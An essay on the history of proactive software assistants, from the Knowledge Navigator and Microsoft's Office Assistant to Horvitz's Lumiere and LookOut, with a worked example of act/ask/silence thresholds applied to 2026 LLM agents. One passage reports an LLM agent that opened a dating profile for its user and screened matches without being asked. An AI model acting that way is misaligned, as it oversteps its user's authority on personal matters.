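# What the history of failed proactive software assistants teaches about deploying agentic AI

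## What a proactive assistant is, and a short history

A proactive assistant is software that offers help or takes actions the user did not specifically request. Most software, such as a word processor or a search engine, acts only in response to user input. The best-known proactive assistant is Microsoft's Office Assistant of the late 1990s, an animated paper clip that appeared beside a document and offered help with it. Users called it Clippy, and many turned it off.

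Software companies and university laboratories built several proactive assistants in the 1990s and 2000s. Meanwhile, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, measured how much interruptions disrupt people, when people trust automation and how much control they want to keep. In autumn 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a proactive assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. These assistants can read a person's email, fill in forms and spend money. How well the older record applies to them depends on how similar the two generations are, and calling both "proactive" obscures some of the differences.

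### The main terms

The vocabulary for proactive assistants comes largely from a 1990s argument. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a transcript of their public debates, sets out two ways of designing software.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In a direct manipulation interface, the user acts on visible objects, for example by dragging a file into a folder. Each step is reversible, and Shneiderman's standard was that its effect should appear within a tenth of a second. One of his demonstrations, FilmFinder, let users filter films themselves and didn't guess what they might like to watch. It showed films as dots on a chart, with the year along one axis and popularity up the other. Moving a slider for running time immediately removed the longer films, and titles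 appeared once fewer than 25 dots remained.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory spoke for interface agents, the 1990s name for software that watches a user, learns preferences and takes initiative on the user's behalf. She gave four marks that set a software agent apart from other programs:

- It is personalised: it holds a record of one user's habits, preferences and interests.
- It is proactive: it can start something on the strength of that record, where in ordinary software all the initiative comes from the user.
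- It is long-lived: it keeps running while the user does other things.
- It is adaptive: it follows the user's interests as they change.

An alarm clock goes off unprompted but fails most of this test. Maes compared a software agent to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what the customer likes. She argued for building agents because people had more to keep track of each year, on networks that changed constantly, and anyone with too much to do eventually has to delegate. She did not think an agent needed a face or a voice, and she saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation, since users would still want a good interface for everything the agent failed to predict. Shneiderman worried about whether users could still predict the software and take responsibility for the results.

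That dispute led to a third design, mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the user or the software may take the next step, depending on which is better placed to do so. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation in this way, and illustrated the idea with Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings.

An LLM agent is a large language model that plans and carries out tasks with tools, accounts and a computer. The Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (ABC News, 2026) uses email to show how an agent differs from a chatbot: a chatbot helps draft a reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it. Many LLM agents are not proactive and run only when somebody gives them a job. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes those that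 take initiative as "stateful and proactive", where "stateful" means that they carry information over from one session to the next. This is close to what Maes described in 1997, and by Meta's own description, Muse has all four of her marks.

### Three things that "proactive" covers

People use the word for three kinds of behaviour, which go wrong in different ways.

The simplest form of proactive behavior is speaking without being asked. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces Meta's publicity for Muse, which includes the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" Nothing happens unless the user says yes, so a poor suggestion takes a moment of the user's attention and perhaps some patience.

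When software acts unasked, the user finds out afterwards, if at all. Maes suggested during the debates that an autofocus camera is an agent of a sort, because it picks the point of focus and the photographer seldom thinks about it. As she spoke, Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with Shneiderman's own autofocus camera. He did not know that it focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Almost all the photographs were unusable, and Shneiderman learned this only when he went through the slides. The consequences can be more serious. In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, told reporters that his LLM agent had opened a profile for him on a dating site and begun screening matches. He had set the agent up to explore what it could do and had not explicitly told it to look for a partner.

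A proactive assistant may also carry on a delegated task unattended. Kasbah, an online marketplace from Maes's group, let people hand the sale of a second-hand CD to an agent. In her example, the owner first asks $12, will accept $9, allows two months and wants the price held until near the end. The agent then haggles with buyers or their agents. The owner has asked for a sale, but not for any particular offer to any particular buyer, which is why the definition of a proactive assistant refers to a request for "that particular" help or action. The danger is that the agent will meet a situation its instructions don't cover.

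Most complaints about the Office Assistant are about it speaking unasked. The products of 2026 do all three, often within one errand. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes an assistant that looks through connected accounts for unpaid invoices and drafts reminders without waiting for a prompt. Writing the draft is an unasked action, but it is harmless while the draft is unsent. For sending, makers mostly rely on an approval request, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to permit a particular action. So a finding about badly timed suggestions may apply quite directly to a message about Halloween costumes but be little help in deciding how an agent should bargain over a car.

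### From the Knowledge Navigator to Claude Duet

Apple's Knowledge Navigator was a five-minute video of an imagined software assistant. Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, says he and his colleagues at Apple made it to support a speech by John Sculley, Apple's chief executive. Sculley spoke at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education, which Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* places in October 1987. (Shneiderman dated the video to 1988 in the debate, but the library record of Apple's *EDUCOM '87* (1987), a recording of the keynote, supports the earlier year.) The video showed a professor at a tablet-like computer with an agent called Phil. Willison (2024), in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, notes that it depicted agents that could talk with their users, do research and manage a calendar. Dubberly Design Office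 recalls that, while the team was working on the video, the computer scientist Alan Kay told them that the likelihood of the technology mattered less than whether people would want to use technology in this way.

Microsoft Bob followed in 1995. It replaced the usual home computer screen with drawings of rooms, where cartoon characters offered guidance. Microsoft soon withdrew it.

Microsoft introduced the Office Assistant in Office 97, which reached customers around the start of 1997. The assistant was an animated character in Word, Excel and the other Office programs that offered tips and help based on what the user seemed to be doing. Users found it intrusive, and Microsoft later turned it off by default and then removed it.

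The MIT agents belong to the same years. Maes's group had several running by 1997, Kasbah among them, and most did their work by making suggestions:

- Letizia, by Henry Lieberman, followed a person's web browsing, collected keywords from the pages and looked ahead along the links for others of interest.
- The Remembrance Agent brought up earlier messages from the sender of whatever email was on the screen.
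- Yenta compared keywords from different people's files and email and introduced users who shared a rare interest.
- Firefly recommended films and other entertainment, and became a company that Maes helped to found.

Kasbah had been through tests with 200 people, and the group was preparing a trial for the 15,000 people at MIT.

The assistants of the 2010s ran on phones and speakers. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Google released Google Now in 2012. In 2014 Microsoft introduced Cortana, and Amazon released the Echo, a speaker with the assistant Alexa. These assistants mostly responded to commands. Google Now was the most proactive, showing cards about traffic or an upcoming flight before anyone asked. People generally kept using these assistants for short requests.

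The present period began with OpenClaw, free, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's own computer and accounts and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025 and, after several earlier names, named it OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By then, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the name, more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, which is roughly a public bookmark. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that people used the software to send and summarise email, manage calendars and check in for flights.

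Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it as they would a friend, and it also makes suggestions unprompted. Meta (2026) says that Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and that it checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase.

OpenAI released dots on 29 September. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT that has its own cloud computer and works towards a goal between conversations. The user defines what it may do on its own. From 28 October, some American subscribers could also have their dot proactively text them updates (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

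Claude Duet, the latest of the group, became available as a research preview on 21 October (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). It is an agent for email, calendars and follow-up work that sends a briefing each morning and then stays quiet until something needs the user. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, shows a sample exchange in which the agent has filled in a county health permit form for a new café and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee.

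The Office Assistant ran inside the program the user was working in and responded to what happened there, whereas the newest "always-on" agents are off most of the time. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, an event such as a new message or a timer starts a run, the model does its work, the system saves a record, and everything stops until the next event. OpenClaw's timer goes off every 30 minutes by default. The program then sends the model a standing instruction to read a short checklist, follow it strictly and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program discards this acknowledgement, so the user sees nothing. It sends real alerts to an outside chat app only after the owner has chosen where they should go.

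Each of these checks costs money. Shao reports that Duet looks at connected accounts every few hours because continual checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Cost did not limit the assistants of the 1990s in the same way, since watching for a pattern of keystrokes on the user's own machine cost almost nothing. Falling prices will weaken the limit on today's agents. Anthropic attributes the return of always-on agents to cheaper models and to better judgment about what users intend and when to check in with them. Research on the older assistants can help test the claim about judgment.

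### What it means to say that an assistant failed

People call nearly everything on this list before 2025 a failure, and they mean several things by it.

Bob failed in the sense that Microsoft withdrew it, and Shneiderman was already calling it "a failed product" in 1997. But the withdrawal may reflect sales, price or a change of strategy as much as how users felt about unrequested help.

The Office Assistant was on millions of computers whose owners had bought Office for other reasons. They switched the assistant off and kept the rest of the software. This kind of failure is the most informative for deploying agentic AI, because these people already had the assistant and still rejected it.

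Mockery is weaker evidence. People widely mocked the Office Assistant, but they also mocked the Knowledge Navigator, which the public had never used and was judging from a film. "People said, 'Well, this is absurd,'" Sculley told Business Insider. A good part of what the film showed has since become ordinary.

The unprompted suggestions that assistants made in the 2010s probably failed mainly by being ignored. People kept their phones and speakers and still asked them for the weather. This kind of failure is easy to miss because people who ignore a suggestion don't complain or change their settings.

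The MIT agents fit none of these descriptions well. They were mostly research prototypes, which normally end when the research does. Firefly's method, collaborative filtering, recommends to one person what people of similar taste have liked, and even Shneiderman expected it to become important. He also pointed out that Firefly didn't use the word "agents" to describe its service. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been invisible. A list of famous assistants will therefore make proactive software look worse than it was, because the kinds that worked tended to stop being called assistants.

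It is too early to apply any of these labels to the products of 2026. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter use it on any given day, according to Shao. People are not ignoring Muse as a whole, but the figures do not separate those who gave it a job from those who welcomed an unrequested suggestion. Only the second group would be comparable to users of the Office Assistant.

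## The Office Assistant and why people rejected it

The Office Assistant grew out of Lumiere, a project that Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research began in 1993 to work out what software users were trying to do and when they would want help. The Office Assistant used only part of this research and left out nearly everything the researchers had designed for deciding when to interrupt.

### How Lumiere worked

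*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which hidden people play the part of a machine. The researchers first wanted to know how well a person could do the job they had in mind for the software. They told people of varying skill, who worked through tasks in Excel, that an experimental help system was following their activity and would occasionally guess how to help. In fact, experts in another room were watching a copy of the screen and typing the advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The experts did not know which tasks the researchers had set.

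The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard, and they were usually unsure of the person's goal and of whether any particular advice would be worth giving. Bad advice led people astray. They read it carefully, even though they knew the system was experimental, and often tried whatever feature it mentioned. The expert would see them using that feature, conclude that the guess had been right, and send more advice based on the same wrong guess. With practice, the experts became more cautious, writing "if you are trying to do x, then..." and breaking their advice into small steps.

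For the software version, the Excel team built a special copy of the program that reported mouse and keyboard actions, the opening and closing of menus, and the cells or charts the user selected. One click means little by itself, so the researchers wrote a small language for combining events into patterns. One of its operators counted how often something happened within a set time, another checked whether events came in a given order, and a third detected a stretch with no action. Designers could use these to define patterns such as "the user paused after scrolling" or what the team called "menu surfing". The patterns they looked for came from the study with the hidden experts and included hunting through menus, stopping suddenly after a burst of work, undoing something just done, and doing something the long way when there was a shortcut.

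These patterns fed a Bayesian model, which uses evidence to revise the probability of each thing the user might need. At its simplest, the calculation is:

P(need | actions) ∝ P(need) × P(actions | need)

The probability that a user has a particular need, given what they have just done, is proportional to how common that need is multiplied by how likely those actions would be if the user had it. The model also included distraction as a cause of pauses, because people tend to pause when their phone rings as well as when they want help. Older evidence counted for less, and for some actions the experts set a "half-life", measured by how many things the user had done since.

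The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. Between sessions, it kept a record of the tasks a user had completed and the help topics they had read, and used this to adjust its estimates to that user's skill. If the user typed a question, the system searched it for about 600 terms and combined the evidence from those terms with evidence from the user's actions.

Knowing what help somebody needs doesn't settle whether to offer it. Lumiere therefore made a separate estimate of whether the user would want help at that moment. Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, an account on his own website, describes this as the probability that the user "would not mind being bothered". The system offered help only when the estimate passed a threshold, and the user set the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The slider appeared along with every piece of unrequested advice,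 so an annoyed user had the remedy at hand. (The team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing the costs and benefits of an alert.)

In one demonstration, a user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. A small window then appeared with suggestions, but whatever the user typed still went into the spreadsheet. If the user ignored the window, it displayed "Sorry for the Bother..." and disappeared. Lumiere did not offer unrequested help again until its list of likely topics had changed. It could also offer no help during a session and then recommend reading at the end, based on the problems it had detected.

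Horvitz and his colleagues built a proactive assistant that was easy to ignore. But they tested the idea mostly in laboratories and demonstrations, so no one knows how people would have felt about it after a year of daily work.

### What Microsoft shipped

The Answer Wizard, in Office 95, was the first part of Lumiere to reach customers. It let people ask for help in their own words, so someone who asked how to print sideways would get the instructions for landscape printing. It responded only to questions, and it seems to have caused little trouble.

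The Office division wanted something more ambitious for the next version. Steven Sinofsky, who led the design team for Office 97, recounts in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that Office had so many commands that customers were requesting features it already had. In most workplaces, people relied on a "guru", a colleague who had mastered the software. Microsoft wanted to build the guru into the program. It would answer plain questions, watch what the user was doing, and have a personality that made the computer less frightening.

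The Assistant covered far more of Office than Lumiere had covered of Excel, but it had much less evidence to go on. Horvitz and colleagues listed the differences in 1998, while the product was still on sale:

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40 | Up to thousands in each program |
| Evidence from behaviour | Patterns of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
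| Record of the user's skill | Yes, kept between sessions | None |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately from them |
| Bayesian estimate of when to offer help | Yes, with a threshold set by the user | Not used |

The Bayesian part of the Assistant ran only when the user called on it. In Microsoft's blog post *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky gave the example of someone who chose Print, cancelled, and chose Print again. If that person then clicked on the character, it would bring up help with printing. According to Horvitz, the Office team put "a relatively simple rule-based system" on top, which brought the character forward with unrequested tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. They hoped that later versions would use their own method for deciding when to interrupt, together with windows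 that users didn't have to dismiss.

The most famous rule was in Word. If a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant said the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Hardcore Software calls this "really *the* mistake" of the product. The team had thought it harmless because Word already advertised its letter-writing feature at that point, in a yellow bar across the top of the screen. Users who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms with options that mostly went unused.

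Why the Office team used rules is disputed. The Economist's *Son of paperclip* (2001), about Horvitz's later work, reported that his original program used Bayesian methods to decide both when to appear and what to say. According to the article, Microsoft thought the program was too cautious and substituted a cruder method so that the paper clip would appear more often, and Horvitz had wondered ever since whether he should have fought harder. The article hurt Sinofsky, who considered the Assistant as much the researchers' work as his own team's. In his account, the artificial intelligence was "inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and the system had too many decisions to make at any moment to be truly helpful.

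Both men had a reputation to protect, but their accounts may describe the same behavior. If a system can seldom tell with confidence what the user needs, a sensible threshold will keep it from offering help most of the time. A researcher would consider that proper caution, while a product manager preparing for a launch could easily think the feature doesn't work.

### How people received it, and how it ended

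Complaints began within months. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) collected them from online discussion groups, where people called the characters "pesky", "rude" and "too cutesy". One user said they were already irritated by the time they clicked for help, and a winking, grinning cartoon was like a slap in the face. Sinofsky replied that such posts came from a small and unrepresentative group. He said that feedback on the Assistant had been overwhelmingly positive and that several corporations had told him they were upgrading because of it.

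He was right that discussion groups are a poor sample, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have had a good one either. In WNYC's *Mr. Clippy* (2001), a radio interviewer asked Lisa Gurry, an Office product manager, about the market research behind the decision to demote the Assistant. She said most of it was "actually anecdotal", and her examples were comments from customers and a television sketch in which somebody shot the paper clip.

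Chris Pratley, another Microsoft manager, gave the closest thing to an estimate of how many users liked the Assistant. *clippy and user experience* (Kennedy, 2004) reports his view that people split about evenly between love and hate. Pratley still considered this a failure, because many of those who disliked the Assistant disliked it strongly. His figure is best treated as an informed impression, though it fits with the letters Microsoft was still getting years later from people who loved "the little guy".

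Some groups may have liked the Assistant less than others. The Atlantic's *Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015), which draws on a documentary, reports that it was especially unpopular with women, and that ten of the twelve characters supplied with the software were male. Sinofsky, however, remembers the early tests bringing surprise and, more often than most people would now believe, praise. Microsoft ran many tests in several countries, so both accounts could be accurate.

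Microsoft withdrew the Assistant in two steps. In April 2001 it announced that Office XP, due on 31 May, would come with the Assistant switched off, though users could turn it back on (Microsoft, 2001). It removed the Assistant altogether in Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*. Few people seem to have minded that the Assistant was off by default during the almost six years in between.

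Microsoft's official explanation was that Office XP was so easy to use that the Assistant was no longer necessary. Its advertising was more open about the Assistant's unpopularity. The company ran a website with the unemployed paper clip's résumé and cartoons in which it begged people not to buy the new software. ClickZ's *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign* reports that the comedian Gilbert Gottfried voiced the paper clip, and CIOL's *Microsoft’s ‘Clippy’ to pitch in for new Office* notes that he had built his career on a grating stage personality. WNYC's interviewer, citing The New York Times, said the joke cost half a million dollars out of a $30 million campaign. Gurry agreed with her that customers could switch the paper clip off in the version they already owned.

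The campaign makes later evidence harder to interpret, because from 2001 onwards people who said they hated the Assistant were agreeing with its maker. The jokes continued long after the product was gone. Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) asked in *Intelligent Failures* why the character was still so popular in internet memes. They concluded that people use it to criticise today's digital assistants, because it was an early assistant that did its job badly.

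### Swartz's thesis

The study most directly about why people disliked the Office Assistant is *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, an undergraduate thesis by Luke Swartz, of Stanford University's class of 2003. It combined a theoretical analysis with interviews and an experiment. According to the Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz asked whether the failure was "one of implementation or one of concept", meaning whether Microsoft had carried out a good idea badly or whether a small character that offers help is inherently annoying. He concluded that the implementation and the concept were both at fault.

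The interviews with Word users showed that many misunderstood what the Assistant was. Nova (2009) quotes the passage in *About why people hate Clippy*. Beginners, whom Microsoft most wanted to help, were at least somewhat confused about what the Assistant was for. They were also unlikely to look for help on the computer, since they preferred to ask a person. More experienced users blamed the Assistant for things it hadn't done, such as Word's automatic formatting. Swartz thought these users saw Word as a tool that does nothing by itself, so they blamed anything they hadn't asked for on the one part of the program that looked alive.

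In the experiment, people used different versions of an agent. Swartz found that labels affected how people saw it, whether the label was the program's name for the agent or the user's own idea of what it was. The agent's appearance and behaviour also mattered, including whether it was a character, whether it was polite and whether it told jokes. These effects interacted, so people could react differently to the same joke or face depending on what the label had led them to expect.

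Swartz concluded that designers should make users feel in control of the program and make agents follow human etiquette. He thought the Assistant broke both rules, and that its main fault was the letter-writing tip. He also found that some people considered the Assistant helpful and even entertaining. He liked some of the animations but kept his own Assistant switched off.

The experiment is valuable because it varied the agent deliberately, whereas most other evidence about the Assistant consists of opinions and memories. It shows that labels, looks and manners can change how people respond. It cannot show how much each contributed to the Office Assistant's unpopularity, because that also depended on experiences that build up over weeks, such as seeing the same suggestion many times. The interviews may be unreliable for a different reason: Swartz probably spoke to people who had already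 seen Microsoft make fun of the paper clip, and some of them may have been repeating a familiar joke.

### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that the Assistant guessed wrong, but this is incomplete. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a historian's review of what went wrong, notes that the Assistant could recognise only a few situations and had very limited advice for them. It had also lost most of the evidence that Lumiere used, as the table above shows. But the tip that people hated most was based on a correct guess, since someone who types "Dear" and a name at the top of a blank page is almost certainly writing a letter.

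Horvitz and his colleagues had distinguished a user's goal, which is the task in hand, from a need, which is information or an automated action that would make the task quicker or easier. Under the rule, the Assistant offered help once it detected the goal, without evidence that the user needed any. A student quoted by The Harvard Crimson complained that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two".

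There is also good evidence that people rejected the Assistant because of its bad timing. SIGCIS compares it to an oblivious roommate who barges in and starts talking. The designers tried to prevent this by programming the character to move out of the way while the user was typing or scrolling. But the letter tip was bound to interrupt, because it appeared between the greeting and the first sentence. Unlike Lumiere, the letter rule didn't look for signs that the user was having difficulty before it offered help.

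SIGCIS contrasts the Office Assistant with the red line that a word processor draws under a misspelled word. The red line also appears without being requested, and it is often wrong, since it marks many correctly spelled surnames. People tolerate it because they can deal with it when they like or ignore it. This comparison is strong evidence that people don't reject software merely because it acts unasked or makes mistakes.

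Another complaint was that the Assistant never learned. It treated a lawyer writing her thousandth letter the same as a child writing his first. Horvitz and colleagues state outright that the product had no persistent user profile and did not reason about users' competence. How much this annoyed people is less certain, but repetition comes up constantly in the complaints. One user told a discussion group in 1997 that the paper clip stopped looking cute "after a couple of times".

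Pratley made the related point, in a phrase that SIGCIS repeats, that Microsoft had optimised the Assistant for first-time use. This would explain how the product got through so much testing. Microsoft began intensive trials in early 1994, and some of the team flew to Japan and Europe to repeat them. But people in usability laboratories and focus groups are usually seeing a product for the first time. If they found the Assistant charming at first but would have tired of it within a month, short tests would have missed the change. Gurry's recollection that the paper clip was "quite popular" when it first appeared fits this explanation. However, Sinofsky says that some technical users wanted to turn it off as soon as they saw it, so not everyone who rejected the Assistant did so because they had grown tired of it.

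Many people blamed the character itself. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, criticised it before the product existed. During demonstrations he would act out a user who kept clicking "next" and grew desperate for the "clown" to get out of the way. Hardcore Software says the team realised early that any controversy would be about the character, not the help it gave. Microsoft had taken the idea partly from research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford, who found that people treat computers socially. Nass later attributed the hatred to the Assistant's bad manners.

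The team also made the character hard to avoid by having it deliver routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file, so people saw it even when it had no advice to give. Swartz's experiment supports the view that appearance matters. But customers could replace the paper clip with a dog, a cat or a plain Office logo, and doing so did not improve the tips.

Swartz favoured loss of control as the explanation, and the evidence for it goes beyond what people told him. Salon reported in 1997 that users could turn the Assistant off, "although not without some effort". Kennedy quotes Pratley as saying that it sometimes came back afterwards, and that Microsoft fixed the causes only in Office XP. Users who dismissed the paper clip and saw it return had good reason to feel that someone else was running the program. The confusion over automatic formatting would have made matters worse, because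 people who believed that the Assistant was changing their documents would have found it far more intrusive than it was.

Sinofsky now also argues that Microsoft misunderstood the problem. The team believed that the complexity of Office was holding people back, but he came to think that people were mainly afraid that one wrong step would destroy hours of work. He noticed that children, who didn't have this fear, enjoyed using the same software. If he is right, people needed a safer way to experiment rather than more advice. Shneiderman had similarly argued that every step should be reversible. Sinofsky bases his explanation on experience and doesn't cite a study.

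These explanations are hard to separate because the Assistant's worst moments involved several of them at once. Sinofsky and Swartz, who had very different positions, both picked out the letter tip. It used a cartoon to interrupt a competent person in the middle of a task with help they didn't need, and it did the same thing the next time. An experiment could have removed these features one by one, but Microsoft had little reason to run it after deciding to retire the product.

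### Would better inference have saved it?

In a popular version of the story, the researchers built an intelligent system, the product team replaced it with a stupid one, and so people hated the result. This version comes mainly from The Economist's article, and documents from the time support part of it. Microsoft left out the Bayesian method for deciding when to interrupt, and the researchers objected beforehand.

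The article also offered some evidence that the method worked. Horvitz had gone on to build Priorities, a program that ranked incoming email by urgency and decided whether to alert the user, and many people inside Microsoft were using it. But email is an easier case, because the program could learn from what people did with their messages. A message deleted unread was probably unimportant, and one answered immediately probably mattered. Priorities also reduced the interruptions people already got from email, while the Assistant added new, unwanted ones.

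Dennis Kennedy, who wrote about Pratley's estimate, was a fan of the Assistant and couldn't imagine why anyone would turn it off, so his account is useful evidence about the quality of its inference. He used it by clicking on the paper clip and typing a question, and he found that the answers were "nearly always exactly on point". He was praising the Bayesian half of the product, which responded to requests. This gives the researchers some support, since their part of the Assistant seems to have worked well for him, but it is also a reason to doubt that unrequested help was necessary at all.

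The researchers' own study provides stronger evidence against the popular story. The hidden experts were people who knew the software well and could see everything the user did on the screen. No program of the 1990s could have matched their understanding, but they were often unsure what users wanted, and their mistakes misled users. They improved partly by saying less and phrasing it more carefully. Better inference would have meant fewer bad suggestions, but watching someone's screen gave even a human expert only limited evidence of what that person needed.

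Other parts of Lumiere's design may also deserve credit that the popular story gives to its inference. Lumiere had a slider to control interruptions and a window that closed by itself, and it didn't immediately repeat advice that a user had ignored. None of these features requires much intelligence. Users might have tolerated a crude set of rules with the same slider and window, and they might still have rejected an excellent model that gave its advice through a bouncing paper clip. Horvitz wanted both the inference and the interface features, and Lumiere and the Office Assistant never competed for the same customers, so we can't tell how much each change would have contributed.

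People inside Microsoft also disagreed about the Assistant. Pratley wrote that many in the Office group thought the idea would have failed even with an ideal implementation, while others believed a little more work would have made it useful to those who wanted it and harmless to everyone else. Julie Larson-Green, a senior Office executive, later said the company had been "ahead of our time". Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* called this "complete nonsense".

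A better model would probably have helped, particularly if it had learned which users already knew how to write a letter, but it probably would not have been enough. If The Economist's account is right, Microsoft had a more careful system and rejected it because it didn't appear often enough. More accurate estimates would not have removed that motive. A company that wants customers to notice a new feature can still lower the threshold for offering help, and the feature will then interrupt people more often.

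## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

Lumiere's users could set its threshold for offering help, but the designer still had to choose the default. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) shows how to calculate a threshold from the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting someone. Researchers who design LLM agents still build on this method.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

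Horvitz begins with software that can either provide a service or do nothing. Because it can't be sure whether the user wants the service, there are four possible outcomes: it may act when the user wants it to, act when the user doesn't, withhold help the user wanted, or rightly stay silent. The designer gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The software then estimates p, the probability that the user wants the service, from evidence such as the words of an email. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

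Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Silence: p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

The software should make whichever choice has the higher expected utility. As p rises, acting becomes more attractive and silence less so, and at one probability, which Horvitz calls p\*, they are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal gives

p\* = L / (L + B)

where L is how much worse an unwanted action is than silence, and B is how much better a wanted action is than silence. If a mistake costs as much as a success gains, the threshold is one half. If it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9.

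The threshold depends on the situation. It should be higher when users are concentrating than when they are idly reading, because an unwanted window bothers them more. It can be lower on a large screen, where the window covers less of the user's work, and for people in a hurry, who lose more when help they wanted doesn't come.

The calculation works only if p is the probability that the user wants the service. A designer who instead set p to the probability that the user was writing a letter would have approved the Office Assistant's letter tip.

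### LookOut and the option of asking

Software can also ask. Asking someone who doesn't want a service is usually less annoying than providing it, but asking someone who does want it is a little worse than just getting on with it. Horvitz adds the expected utility of asking to the comparison, and this produces two thresholds. Below the ask threshold the software should stay silent, above the act threshold it should act, and in between it should ask. (Pattie Maes had earlier given her email agents two similar thresholds, based on their confidence.)

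Horvitz used the method in LookOut, which added automatic scheduling to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut appeared in a Microsoft television commercial in the summer of 1998, according to the web page for Horvitz's companion essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (1999).

When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort documents. The first examples were about 500 messages relevant to scheduling and 500 that were not. If the probability was below the ask threshold, LookOut did nothing. If it was between the ask and act thresholds, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. If it was above the act threshold, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment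 for the user to edit and save.

Even LookOut's automatic actions were therefore mild. A wrong guess usually left the user at about the right place in the calendar, and if the message gave no exact time, LookOut showed the whole week instead of guessing an hour. In the mode with an animated character and speech, the character asked a question, waited, and if no answer came, made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help, or when it heard the user say something like "hmmm". Horvitz also collected data on how long people read a message before they were ready for an offer, and delayed the service accordingly.

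Users could set LookOut's two thresholds directly or enter their own utilities, from which it calculated new ones. They could also have it act only when they clicked its icon. In that mode, a red tick on the icon could show when LookOut would otherwise have stepped in, so a cautious user could check its judgment before relying on it.

Horvitz's paper also gives twelve principles for combining automation with direct manipulation. He presents them as a single list, but they protect four different things:

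| What the principles protect | The principles |
|---|---|
| The user's effort | Automate only where this is really better than doing the job by hand; remember recent exchanges so the user can refer back to them |
| The user's attention | Time services to suit what the user is attending to; ask about important uncertainties, but count the cost of bothering people; behave with the courtesy of a good assistant |
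| The user's control | Let people start and stop a service directly; let them complete or correct its results |
| The user's safety from bad guesses | Allow for uncertainty about goals; weigh the costs and benefits of acting; make wrong guesses cheap and easy to dismiss; do less when less certain; keep learning from the user |

Horvitz describes how LookOut followed the principles but reports no trial comparing it with a version without thresholds, so the case for the method rests mainly on its logic.

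### A worked example

Suppose an assistant reads incoming email and can put meetings in the user's calendar. The values below are invented:

| | User wants the meeting added | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stay silent | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The expected utility of acting is 0.1 + 0.9p, of asking 0.6 + 0.2p, and of silence 0.8 − 0.5p. Asking is better than silence when p is above 2/7, or about 0.29, and acting is better than asking when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would act whenever p was above 0.5 and otherwise stay silent. Being able to ask therefore makes it less likely to act and less likely to ignore someone who wanted help.

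Now suppose that the user wants a meeting added for only 2% of emails, and the assistant has a trigger that fires on 90% of those emails and 10% of the rest. In 1,000 emails, it will fire correctly on 18 of the 20 that matter and wrongly on 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 firings, or 15.5%, are wanted, which is well below the ask threshold, so the assistant should stay silent even when the trigger fires. Asking would be justified only if the trigger fired on fewer than about 4.6% of the irrelevant emails, and acting only if it fired on fewer than about 0.7%.

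The 2% in this example is a base rate, meaning how often people want the service before the software considers any evidence. If users instead wanted meetings added for 25% of emails, the same trigger would be right 75% of the time, and the assistant could act without asking.

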